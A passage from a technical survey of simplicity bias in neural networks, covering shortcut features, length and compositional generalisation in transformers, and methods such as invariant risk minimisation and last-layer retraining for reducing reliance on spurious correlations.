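where C is the sum of the entropies of viewpoints and tasks within each sub-dataset. With one viewpoint and one task in each, C is 0 and the link is 1. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, C is 8 bits and the link falls to one third. The viewpoint still reveals which sub-dataset an example comes from, but a network has to learn more viewpoints to use this, just as it has to memorise more patterns in a larger watermark bank.

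In simulation, more variety within each sub-dataset usually reduced reliance on the viewpoint, except when the variety was correlated with the task. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoints, success on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero.

They also trained a real robot arm on two tasks, each filmed from a different angle. When they swapped the angles, the robot succeeded in 20% of trials. After they added a third task filmed from both angles, the success rate was 75%, and they no longer saw the robot choose its task by the camera angle. The environment therefore needs to vary independently of the label, and a small amount of data in which it does can help more than many new environments that are still correlated with the label.

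### Networks that keep the simple feature

The compression account is consistent with most of Shah and colleagues' experiments, even though their networks ignored complex features despite having enough data to learn them. In those experiments, the simplest feature predicted the label perfectly, so its excess was zero, and the account implies that networks will rely on it at every data size.

The experiment with the noisy linear feature is harder to explain. Encoding the data with a linear rule on that feature takes 0.1 more bits per example than with a slab rule, while the slab rule itself takes only about 50 more bits to describe. A learner that minimises description length should therefore switch to the slab rule after about 500 examples, but the networks never did.

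But 50 bits is the length of a rule written by hand, and the slabs may take far more bits in the network's own code. If a network needs 5,000 examples before it predicts slab labels better than chance, the prequential estimate for the slabs is at least 5,000 bits. Ignoring the linear feature's much shorter code length, the predicted switch would then come after at least 5,000 / 0.1 = 50,000 examples, more than Shah and colleagues used. This is consistent with their finding that 40,000 examples are enough to learn the slabs alone, because on the compression account a complex feature needs more data when it competes with a good shortcut than when it is the only feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR theorem also fits this account.

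The memorised exceptions are stronger evidence against the account. Storing nearly 2,000 of them takes many bits. The two-part objective would penalise the model for those bits, but ordinary training has no term that does so. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) attributes this kind of memorisation to gradient starvation.

The two explanations predict different results for larger data sets. If the only obstacle at 40,000 examples was that the slabs gave a longer description of the data, the same networks should switch to the slabs when trained on enough additional data. If memorisation prevents the switch, the networks could stay with the linear feature for as long as they can still memorise the exceptions, even after the slabs have become the shorter description.

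## When does preferring simplicity help under distribution shift?

The failures described so far came mostly from correlation shift. Other shifts leave the relation between simple features and the label intact, and a preference for simplicity can then improve out-of-distribution accuracy. Marty and colleagues found one such case, in which simplicity bias kept networks from using complex cues that would fail in a new environment. Simplicity bias can also help with new photographs of familiar things, sequences longer than any in training, and new combinations of familiar parts, though it does not always help in any of these settings.

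### New photographs of familiar things

Chang and colleagues varied the strength of simplicity bias in CLIP image models and tested them on several kinds of shifted images. In two ResNet versions, they replaced every ReLU with a function whose smoothness depends on a parameter β, where β = 1 gives the ordinary ReLU and lower values round off its corner. In a vision transformer, they multiplied the scale of each normalisation layer by a constant, where a smaller constant means a stronger bias. They then trained each modified model for ten more passes over a labelled data set, such as CIFAR-10.

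A network is "simple" here if it is more sensitive to low frequencies, the gradual changes of brightness and colour across an image, than to fine detail. Chang and colleagues take two images from different classes and gradually blend only one band of frequencies from the second image into the first. To measure the network's sensitivity to that band, they add up the changes in its score and divide the total by the difference between the two images in that band. The strength of the bias is the low-band sensitivity divided by the high-band sensitivity. For ResNet-50, this ratio rose steadily as β fell.

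| ResNet-50 accuracy | β = 1 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.8 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.0% | 96.2% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 90.2% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with noise, blur, fog and similar | 79.7% | 79.5% | 81.3% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10 under a gradient-based attack | 41.2% | 40.7% | 28.1% | 26.6% |

A stronger simplicity bias raised accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, Recht and colleagues' replica of the CIFAR-10 test set, by 2.1 percentage points, or 42 of its 2,000 images. But errors fell by a similar proportion on both test sets, 17% on CIFAR-10 and 21% on CIFAR-10.1. The gain on the replica may therefore just reflect a better classifier, with no special benefit under shift.

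The attack in the last row uses the network's own gradients to find adversarial perturbations. Chang and colleagues suggest that resisting these perturbations requires a more complex decision boundary, which a stronger simplicity bias discourages. The vision transformer result is consistent with this, since a weaker bias raised its accuracy under the same attack from 21.7% to 32.5%.

Results were mixed on iWildCam, a set of animal photographs from automatic cameras, where the shifted test images come from cameras not used in training. With β = 0.9, the out-of-distribution score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 27.5 to 30.9 for ResNet-101 but fell from 27.4 to 27.0 for ResNet-50. The vision transformer's score rose from 24.7 to about 26.6 whether Chang and colleagues strengthened or weakened the bias, so chance variation between training runs may explain much of the change.

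They also appear to have chosen the best settings by average test score, since they mention no separate validation set. The candidates included the original β = 1, so the chosen setting could not do worse than the original on that average, and selection alone could produce small gains. A smoother activation function may also make a network easier to train, and the experiment does not separate this effect from that of simplicity.

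### Why a short rule can extrapolate

Inputs outside the training range are a harder test, because the training data do not directly determine the answers. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with strings of zeros followed by the same number of ones, such as 01, 0011 and 000111. A learner has to accept these strings and reject all others.

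A learner could store a list of the accepted strings it has seen. The list works on every training string but rejects every longer string, including the ones it should accept. A rule that checks for a block of zeros followed by an equally long block of ones works at any length. If the learner prefers short descriptions, its choice depends on how long the training strings are. If the rule takes 60 bits, a made-up figure, and the list takes one bit per digit, the learner will choose the list when it has fewer than 60 digits in total and the rule when it has more.

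| Longest training string | Bits for the list | Bits for the rule | Shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 6 | 60 | List |
| 10 digits | 30 | 60 | List |
| 16 digits | 72 | 60 | Rule |
| 100 digits | 2,550 | 60 | Rule |

With training strings of at most 4 digits, the simplest description that fits is the list, which gives wrong answers for longer strings. More examples of the same lengths would not help, because there are only 30 such strings and the list already handles all of them. The learner needs longer training strings, because covering them lengthens the list but not the rule.

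*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) proves a guarantee based on this idea. It considers a learner that always picks the least complex C-RASP program that fits its training data. C-RASP is a small programming language for describing computations a transformer can perform. For the simplest class of programs, with numbers of precision at most T, the learner finds the correct program, and so is right at all lengths, once its training data includes every string up to a length of order T². For a class of two-layer programs, the required length grows much faster.

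No such guarantee exists for C-RASP as a whole. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length from a program's size, even for programs of depth two. For a restricted class that matches transformers with fixed-precision numbers, a length exponential in the program's size is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. Preferring the simplest program therefore works for these transformers once the training strings are long enough, but the required length may be impractical.

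### Longer sequences in trained transformers

Transformers often succeed and fail as if they searched for the shortest program, though they do not. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou, Bradley and colleagues wrote programs in RASP-L, a language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. They conjectured that a transformer is likely to succeed on inputs longer than those in training if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and there is no shorter program that fits the training data but fails elsewhere. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) describes this as a specific form of simplicity bias.

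Their experiments largely agreed with the conjecture. Transformers trained to count from one number to another on sequences of up to 50 numbers were almost perfectly accurate on sequences of 100. Transformers trained to sort, find the most common symbol or copy strings with no repeated symbols also worked on longer inputs, and all of these tasks have short RASP-L programs. On addition and parity, for which Zhou and colleagues found no simple program, accuracy was no better than chance on inputs five or more symbols longer than in training.

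Changing a task so that a short program could solve it usually improved the results. For parity, transformers were trained to write down the running answer after each 1 in the input, with labels marking the positions. Every model trained this way on strings of up to 40 digits got strings of 50 digits right.

Changing the training data also helped transformers generalise to longer inputs. With position labels, ordinary addition has a RASP-L program, though a long one. When the summands were random, long chains of carried digits were rare in training, and transformers failed on longer sums that needed them. They succeeded once Zhou and colleagues made long chains common. Transformers trained to count also failed at new lengths if all their training sequences had the same length. In both cases, variety in the training data presumably ruled out simpler programs that worked only on a narrow range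 of inputs.

Zhou and colleagues used the conjecture to design these interventions, which makes them better evidence than the original list of tasks. But finding the shortest program that fits a training set is probably infeasible, so failing to write a short program does not prove that none exists. The conjecture also does not predict how far a model will extrapolate. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a short program may not make a task easy to learn, because a large transformer with random weights initially mixes many computations.

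How well a transformer sorts long lists can depend on its starting weights. Sorting has a one-line RASP-L program, but Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, found that small transformers trained on it reach one of two solutions. All the models had two attention layers, which combine information from different positions, although one layer is enough for the task. Some models did not use the second layer, and removing it did not affect their accuracy, while others needed both. Both kinds sorted lists of 16 numbers perfectly, but only the more complex kind, which used both layers, could sort much longer lists.

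The reason is that longer lists have smaller gaps between neighbouring values. If we draw 16 different numbers from 1 to 128, neighbours in sorted order are on average 7.6 apart. With 64 numbers the average gap is about 2, and with 128 it is exactly 1. The one-layer solution could not sort runs of consecutive numbers even in short lists, but such lists are so rare in training that this weakness did not show. In the two-layer solution, the first layer mostly handles small gaps and also appears to narrow the second layer's search.

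On a related task, finding the smallest number in a list, the simpler solution did better on long lists. The two-layer solution failed when many numbers were close to the minimum, which also happens more often as lists grow. Gatmiry and colleagues measure simplicity by the number of attention layers in use, and conclude that simplicity alone does not predict out-of-distribution behaviour. That behaviour depends on whether a solution's errors fall on inputs that become common after the shift.

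Adjusting the starting scales could also determine the solution in advance. With equal scales for the two layers, 26% of 100 models used both. Raising the second layer's scale from 0.010 to 0.013 increased that share to 100%, while raising the first layer's scale to 0.012 reduced it to zero.

Yang and colleagues changed which rule is simplest by limiting what the model can read. They trained six-layer transformers to evaluate nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result, so the answer here is 7. One model used chain of thought, writing all its steps into a single growing text. The other, a recursive model, started a new text for each subproblem and passed only the answer back. Both learned from the same calculations, with a full text of at most 595 tokens.

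| Length of the full calculation | Chain of thought | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times the training limit | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| More than 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The chain-of-thought model can represent the recursive rule with little added complexity, so the Occam bound is almost as good for it when the distribution stays the same. But the full text also allows shortcuts. For example, a value returned by an inner step may happen to equal the final answer throughout training, and copying it is simpler than doing the calculation. Yang and colleagues proved that if the simplest rule that fits the training data using the full text is shorter than any that reads only the current subproblem, that rule will fail on some familiar subproblem once the surrounding text changes.

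The accuracies in the table do not prove that such shortcuts caused the failure. The recursive model also faces a milder shift, because it reads one subproblem at a time and most subproblems are within the lengths it saw in training.

### Combinations of inputs that never occur in training

Extrapolation can fail even if the length stays fixed. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied functions of yes-or-no inputs when certain combinations of inputs are missing from training. If we write yes as 1 and no as −1, every such function is a sum of products of its inputs. Its degree is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in any one product. The majority vote of three people has degree 3:

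½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

Suppose that voters 1 and 2 never both vote no in the training data. Many functions then fit, and the one with the least weight on high-degree products is

½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃).

This function has degree 2, the lowest possible for a function that agrees with the majority on all six combinations that occur in training. But if voters 1 and 2 vote no and voter 3 votes yes, it gives ½(−1 − 1 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 1, which means yes, although the majority voted no.

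Abbe and colleagues proved that a very wide network in which only the last layer learns will find this lowest-degree solution if the target depends on just a few of many inputs and the activation function meets certain conditions. In experiments with 15 inputs, transformers that could read the whole input at once also came very close to it. Fully connected networks with four hidden layers learned a mixture of the lowest-degree solution and higher-degree products.

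The same preference can explain why parity is hard to extrapolate. With inputs of 1 and −1, parity is the product of all the inputs, so it has the highest possible degree. If there are four inputs and at most two are −1 in training, the lowest-degree solution is right on all the training examples. But it outputs 7 instead of −1 when three inputs are −1, and 17 instead of 1 when all four are.

Low degree doesn't always predict what a transformer learns. Some transformers that read their input strictly from left to right, without position labels, gave substantial weight to the higher-degree solution, depending on the positions of the relevant inputs. Abbe and colleagues also consider a preference for low degree poorly suited to many reasoning tasks, and suggest that a preference for symmetry or short descriptions may work better. Preferring short descriptions would help with learning parity,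 which has a short description.

### New combinations of familiar parts

A preference for short descriptions is especially useful when a task reuses the same parts. Suppose a learner must give a two-digit code to each combination of 10 colours and 10 shapes. In a compositional code, one digit always stands for the colour and the other for the shape. There are about 2.6 × 10¹³ such codes, so specifying one takes 45 bits. Specifying a code that gives each of the 100 objects its own arbitrary pair of digits takes about 525 bits.

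The shorter code also extends to new objects. If a learner sees one shape in all ten colours and one colour in all ten shapes, it has seen 19 objects, and a compositional code determines the signals for the other 81. With an arbitrary code, the learner would have to guess them. But if the real code has exceptions, like irregular verbs in a language, the compositional rule gets those wrong.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Understanding Simplicity Bias towards Compositional Mappings via Learning Dynamics*, argue that compositional codes are the simplest codes that give every object a different label, and that gradient descent usually favours them. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that gives a fuller account of the work, describes an experiment with four objects: a blue box, a red box, a blue circle and a red circle. Of the 256 ways to give them two-digit binary labels,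 8 are compositional and another 16 also give every object a different label. A separate network learned each assignment, and all the networks started from the same weights.

Networks learned the compositional codes faster than the 16 others. Across all 256 assignments, the correlation between description length and learning time was about 0.65 in the default setting. The thesis attributes this to how examples affect each other during learning. Under a compositional code, learning the label of a blue box also moves the network's outputs for blue circles and red boxes toward their correct labels, whereas under the other codes some of these effects conflict.

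The result depended on the network and the optimiser. The relation reversed for a small ResNet trained on images with Adam, with a correlation of −0.51 under cross-entropy loss. The experiment also measured only learning speed. Each network trained on all four objects, so no new combination was left for testing. Faster learning of compositional codes makes success on new combinations more plausible but does not guarantee it. Pruthi and colleagues' transformers, which learned chains of operations on strings, often failed when familiar operations appeared in a new order.

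### Do people generalise in the same way?

People also start with simple rules. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From simple to complex*, asked 87 people to sort pictures of eight bees into good and bad. The bees covered every combination of two wing lengths, two body patterns and two numbers of legs. A rule based on one feature did better than chance but got some bees wrong. Participants saw all eight bees 48 times and got feedback after each answer. Networks with one hidden layer of 20 units learned the same categories.

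Both people and networks learned the bees that fit the simple rules sooner than the exceptions. Rubruck and colleagues also estimated which rule each person was using at each point, using a statistical model in which people switch between rules as they learn. These rules became more sensitive to changes in single features during learning, and so did the networks.

Afterwards, participants classified new pictures of bees with one feature hidden, without feedback. This analysis covers only 20 people, all of whom had learned a category in which any of the three features could serve as a simple first rule. All had reached more than 87.5% accuracy by the end of learning. The more someone had relied on a feature while learning, the more they relied on it for the new pictures. An early simple rule therefore seems to influence how people generalise even after they have learned the exceptions, but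 the correlation does not prove that the rule caused the later choices. The study did not test the networks on the new pictures, so it shows a parallel between people and networks only in the order of learning.

### The condition that the cases share

Whether simplicity helps depends partly on what is simple for the learner. Zhou and colleagues trained a transformer to check whether all of 20 binary digits are 1. The last five digits were 1 in every training example. The lowest-degree solution ignores inputs that never vary in training, which *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) also proves, so it would miss a 0 among those five digits. The transformer caught every such 0. In RASP-L, searching the whole string for a 0 takes one line, and leaving out five positions would make the program longer. Abbe and colleagues reply that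 such results are boundary cases that occur when the target depends on all or nearly all of the inputs. In their own experiments, the preference for low degree returned when they added enough irrelevant inputs.

Even when we know which rule is simplest for a learner, we cannot determine from the training data whether it is the right one. Suppose that in every training example x₁ is 1 and the label equals x₂. The rules x₂ and x₁x₂ both fit perfectly, and a learner that prefers low degree chooses x₂. When x₁ is −1 at test, the two rules give opposite answers, so the learner gets all these new examples right if the true rule is x₂ and all of them wrong if it is x₁x₂. A preference for simplicity therefore helps under distribution shift when the simplest rule that fits the training data, by the learner's own measure, also holds in the new distribution.

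## Can the harm be reduced without losing the benefit?

Several methods greatly improve accuracy when a correlation in the training data no longer holds at test time, but they usually lower in-distribution accuracy by a few points. Each needs an assumption or extra data, because the training examples alone are not enough to determine which features will stay predictive.

### What the training data cannot show

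Suppose that every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and has label 1, while every camel stands on sand and has label 0. The test photographs show cows on sand and camels on grass. There are two ways to continue the labels:

| Classifier | Test A: the label follows the animal | Test B: the label follows the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Shape rule | 100% | 0% |
| Background rule | 0% | 100% |

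The two tests use the same photographs with opposite labels, so any classifier's accuracies on them add up to 100%, and a method that gains on test A must lose equally on test B. People expect test A because they know the task is to recognise animals, but the training labels fit both tests. Unlabelled test photographs would not show which test to expect either, because they are the same in both.

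Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, showed that the problem remains when both features make mistakes and the data come from several environments. In their example, a digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and its colour 85%. Two different processes can produce these data:

- The label depends on the shape. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of examples from one environment and 90% from the other.
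- The label depends on the colour. Shape agrees with the label in 80% of examples from one environment and 70% from the other.

If we mix the two environments equally, both processes give the same distribution of shapes, colours and labels. Lin and colleagues proved that such alternatives exist in general, so a learner that sees only the mixture cannot identify the core feature.

They then built both data sets from handwritten digits. At test, the spurious feature agreed with the label in only 10% of images.

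| Method | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF, which emphasises a first network's errors | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL, which guesses the environments | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, which uses the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. It was the only one of these methods that did well on both data sets, because the environment labels supplied the missing information.

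Environment labels help only if the environments differ enough. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measured how far the spurious features' average values differ between environments. If these averages are the same in every environment, even unlimited data may not identify the core feature. In one setting, halving the difference quadruples the number of examples needed, so a few very different environments can help more than many similar ones. The paper also constructs cases in which an exhaustive search finds the core feature but no fast algorithm can, provided that another problem is as hard as the proof assumes.

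### Treating easy solutions as suspect

One way to choose between features is to assume that the easy one is spurious. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2023), in *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance*, argue that a hard problem is unlikely to have a trivial solution, so we should distrust one that appears to work. Their method uses a small network to find the examples that a trivial solution can handle:

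1. Train a network with very little capacity. Theirs had a single convolutional layer with four channels and no non-linear units before the classification layer.
2. Give each training example the weight 1 − p, where p is the probability that the small network assigns to the correct label.
3. Train a full-size network, multiplying each example's loss by its weight and rescaling the weights within each batch so that they add up to 1.

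An example that the small network classifies correctly with 95% confidence has a weight of 0.05. An example for which it gives two classes equal probability has a weight of 0.5, so it counts ten times as much.

Dagaev and colleagues tested this on all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. They added a shortcut to 30% of the training images, either a short red or blue line in one corner or a faint noise pattern specific to the class. After ordinary training, a ResNet-56 did very well when the shortcut indicated the right class and badly when it indicated the wrong one. With the weights, its accuracy was similarly high in both cases and on images without a shortcut. Accuracy on same-distribution test data fell only slightly.

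The small network's limited capacity was essential. Using its weights, a simple classifier could tell whether an image contained the line 91.5% of the time. With weights from a second ResNet-56, accuracy was 70.0%, the same as always answering "no line". The larger network had also learned the ordinary images, so its weights did not single out the images with the shortcut.

The method backfires when the small network can learn the core feature. This is probably why it helped less on easy pairs such as frogs and ships. The problem would be worse in Murali and colleagues' tests with a harder spurious image. Networks trained in the ordinary way did not rely on that image, but down-weighting the easily solved examples could push a network towards using it.

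Dagaev and colleagues also propose using the small network to warn of possible shortcuts. On digits whose colours matched their classes, a linear classifier scored 97.0% and a ResNet-56 99.9%, but the ResNet-56 fell to 38.4% on ordinary digits. The linear classifier's high score suggested that the task had an easy solution. But it also reached 90.8% when trained and tested on ordinary digits, so a high score does not prove that a shortcut is present.

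Whitening removes a linear classifier's preference for high-variance directions. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that it similarly assumes simple features are spurious. On Waterbirds and CelebA, it raised both the lowest group accuracy and the average across groups. That average weights all groups equally, whatever their size, so it does not measure how whitening affects accuracy on test data from the training distribution.

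### Training models that disagree

A second approach is to train many models that use different features and choose among them later. Shah and colleagues found that ordinary ensembles don't provide this variety, because models with different starting weights learn the same simple feature. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds a penalty for similarity between the models.

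They compare models by their input gradients, which show how much a model's output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. A model that ignores the lower half of an image has a gradient of zero there. The method has four steps:

1. Create a set of small classifiers, say 64, with different random weights. They can share a larger network that extracts features from the images.
2. For every training example and every pair of classifiers, multiply the two input gradients coordinate by coordinate and add up the products. The sum is large when both classifiers depend on the same features in the same way.
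3. Train all the classifiers together to minimise their prediction errors plus a constant times these sums.
4. Use further information to select one classifier, for example a small labelled sample from the test distribution.

Their main test used images made of four tiles, each from a different collection. In training, every tile was predictive of the label, but at test time only one was. The table gives the best model's accuracy for each tile, and the best model usually differs from tile to tile.

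| Informative tile | 32 ordinary models | 96 models with the penalty | Trained with only this tile informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 99.7% | 95.8% | 99.7% |
| House number | 50.0% | 84.7% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 51.2% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 50.1% | 61.7% | 68.7% |

All the ordinary models relied on the digit. Dropout and spectral decoupling did not help much, and models trained with them scored at most 55% on the other three tiles. With the penalty, each of the other tiles was used by some models.

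This approach is less risky than assuming that the easy feature is spurious. If the digit were the core feature, a good selector could still pick a model that uses it, though the model would score about 4 points lower. But the penalty produces worse models as well as better ones, so a bad selector can do harm.

The gains on ordinary photographs were much smaller. One data set shows people doing six activities, with different settings in the test images, such as climbing on ice instead of rock. The accuracy of the best of 64 models rose from 64.9% to 67.1%, but spectral decoupling alone gave 67.0%. On PACS, which tests networks on a style of picture missing from training, the best model's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.2%. Teney and colleagues chose the best models by their test accuracy, so these figures show what a perfect selector could achieve. They also acknowledge that the candidates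 may not include a robust model. Training too few models may leave core and spurious features mixed in one model, while training too many may split the core solution between several.

Two related methods, DivDis and D-BAT, use unlabelled data from outside the training distribution to find models that differ. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) reports that their success depends heavily on how often the spurious feature agrees with the true label in those data. A user cannot measure this agreement directly without labels. Neither method was best in every case.

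### Adding examples on which the correlation breaks

The most direct remedy is to give more weight to examples on which the spurious feature is wrong. In the opening cow-and-camel example, the background agrees with the label in 95% of photographs and the shape in 93%. If we weight the 5% of photographs where the background is wrong to count as much as the other 95%, the background rule's weighted accuracy drops to 50%, and shape becomes the better feature. Switching to shape lowers accuracy on the original distribution by two percentage points, and no remedy that ignores the background can avoid this loss.

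Someone still has to decide which feature defines the groups. If we balanced the photographs by whether the shape agrees with the label, shape would no longer predict the label but the background still would, so the same procedure would teach the network the spurious feature.

Last-layer retraining applies the idea to a small part of the network. Kirichenko and colleagues call their version deep feature reweighting:

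1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the training data.
2. Discard its last layer, which combines the internal features into an answer, and freeze the rest.
3. Take held-out data with known groups. Keep the whole of the smallest group and an equally large random sample of each other group.
4. Fit a new last layer to these examples, with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights that encourages it to drop irrelevant features.
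5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random samples, and average the resulting weights.

They tested it on four standard data sets. The only one not yet described, CivilComments, contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, and the spurious feature is whether a comment mentions a demographic group such as women or Muslims. The averages below weight each group by its share of the training data, so they estimate in-distribution accuracy.

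| Data set | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, last layer retrained | Average, ordinary training | Average, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Accuracy on the worst group rose by 9 to 41 points, while average accuracy fell by 1 to 5. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, gave similar results. It gives more weight to whichever group the network currently performs worst on, so it needs a group label for every training example, whereas last-layer retraining needs group labels only for the held-out data.

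Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why retraining had sometimes seemed to help even without balanced held-out data. They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the first training and the retraining. Retraining helped significantly only when the held-out data were more balanced than the training data, and it did harm when they were less balanced. The benefit therefore comes mainly from better group balance, not from training in two stages. Equal groups are not always best, since accuracy on MultiNLI's worst group fell as the groups approached equal size.

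### Using errors in place of group labels

When the groups are unlabelled, a network's errors can help identify the minority group, because a network that relies on a spurious feature tends to fail on that group. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one network, finds the examples it gets wrong, and gives them more weight when training a second. In Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, lower than last-layer retraining but much higher than ordinary training. JTT still used group labels to choose its settings.

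Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) combines the same idea with last-layer retraining. Within a class, it weights each held-out example in proportion to e^(−γp), where p is the probability the first network gave the correct label and γ is an adjustable constant. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts 30 times as much as one with p = 0.95. Hill and colleagues conclude that AFR works mainly because these weights make the groups more equal.

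Errors are a good substitute only if the first network relies almost entirely on the spurious feature. Qiu and colleagues found that networks do not always learn the spurious feature in a separate, earlier phase, so stopping the first network early may not isolate it. If the first network has learned the core feature instead, its errors are the examples where the core feature is unclear or the label is wrong. A method can perform very badly when it infers the wrong environments, as EIIL did when colour was the core feature and its accuracy was 17.8%.

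Despite this risk, the approach has continued to improve. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) use it to choose a small training set without any group labels:

1. Train a first network and, after each pass through the data, give more weight to the examples it already fits well. This strengthens its reliance on whatever is easy.
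2. Freeze the first network and train a second one on the sum of both networks' outputs. The second gains little from repeating what the first has learned, so it has to learn other features.
3. Average each example's loss over training, separately for each network. The first average measures how hard the spurious part of the example is, and the second how hard the core part is. Such averages are a cheap stand-in for how much a network has to memorise an example.
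4. Select examples that the first network found hard, then fill any remaining places with easy ones that cover the whole range of core difficulty.
5. Train a new network in the ordinary way on the selected examples, which make up 10% of the data.

| Images | Worst group, all data | Worst group, selected 10% | Average, all data | Average, selected 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 91.9% | 98.0% | 92.8% |
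| Coloured digits | 56.6% | 83.4% | 76.0% | 91.8% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 79.4% | 87.3% | 85.0% |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% | 84.3% | 83.3% | 86.9% |

Training on a random 10% of Waterbirds gave only 62.2% accuracy on the worst group, so the choice of images matters, not just the smaller number. A random sample with equal groups gave 92.7%, slightly more than the new method, but drawing it requires group labels. On the coloured digits, colour agrees with the label in 99.5% of training images, so a network that relies on colour should score far above 76% on similar test images. The test set probably has a different mix of colours and labels, so the gain in average accuracy there does not show that the method preserves accuracy on test data from the training distribution.

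Fazla and Hashemi's main assumption is that the spurious feature's strength, multiplied by 2α − 1, exceeds the core feature's strength, where α is the share of examples in the majority group. The spurious feature must therefore be more than 1.11 times as strong as the core feature at α = 0.95, and more than twice as strong at α = 0.75. Their theory does not cover cases where networks learn the core feature faster than the spurious one.

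### Whether the network learned the core feature

Last-layer retraining, AFR and whitening can only reuse features that the frozen part of the network already computes. Group DRO, JTT and the two methods that down-weight or discard easy examples train a whole network, so the network can learn a feature that ordinary training suppressed. The diversity method can also achieve this, unless its models share a frozen feature extractor.

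There is good evidence that ordinary networks learn the core feature on the standard image benchmarks. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared on its usual background. It scored 38.4% on the worst combination of bird and background, but 94% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%. However, the first network had already trained on ImageNet, so it may have learned to recognise birds there. Qiu and colleagues found that core and spurious features form two separate subnetworks, which also supports retraining, because a new last layer can then rely on the core subnetwork and ignore the spurious one.

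But this assumption can fail, as it did for photographs stacked with digits that always matched the label. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out that a network can discard important features before the last layer. They fit the new classifier to features selected from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

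Retraining only the last layer also has a limited effect on which features a network uses. When an image has the shape of one object and the texture of another, an ordinary ImageNet network follows the shape in 21% of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on images with misleading textures, which raised the share to 34% but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training the whole network on such images raised the share to 81%, with an ImageNet accuracy of 60.3%.

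### Keeping several hypotheses until test time

Some methods adjust a trained network on unlabelled test images. They usually change its normalisation layers, which rescale its internal signals, to make its predictions more confident. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Five runs on blurred photographs, differing only in random seed, ended with almost the same uncertainty (0.241 to 0.249), but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%.

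They therefore keep several copies of the normalisation layers and adapt them all at once. A penalty keeps the copies different, for instance by discouraging similar input gradients, as in the diversity method. The final prediction is the average of all the copies' predictions, so there is no need to select a single copy.

When a vision transformer adapted to one image at a time on ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage, its accuracy was 60.6% with the best single-copy method, 62.2% with a plain average of several copies, and 63.4% with the best diversity penalty, compared with 29.9% without adaptation. Averaging alone therefore accounted for more than half of the diversity penalty's gain over the best single-copy method.

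These photographs test robustness to damaged images, where the relation between the object and the label stays the same. Correlation shift is harder for this approach, because the unlabelled cows on sand fit both test A and test B. Averaging avoids committing to one hypothesis, but if most of the copies rely on the background, their average will too.

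## Does the argument carry over to pretrained and language models?

Most controlled experiments on simplicity bias used small networks trained from random weights. Developers instead pretrain large models on huge, varied data and then fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller data set chosen for a task. Pretraining changes which features are simple for a network, so the same bias can lead it to rely on different features. Large models still rely on spurious features, but researchers have rarely measured whether those features are simpler than the core ones. There is therefore little evidence for Harshay Shah and colleagues' explanation in large models.

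### How pretraining can make a complex feature cheap

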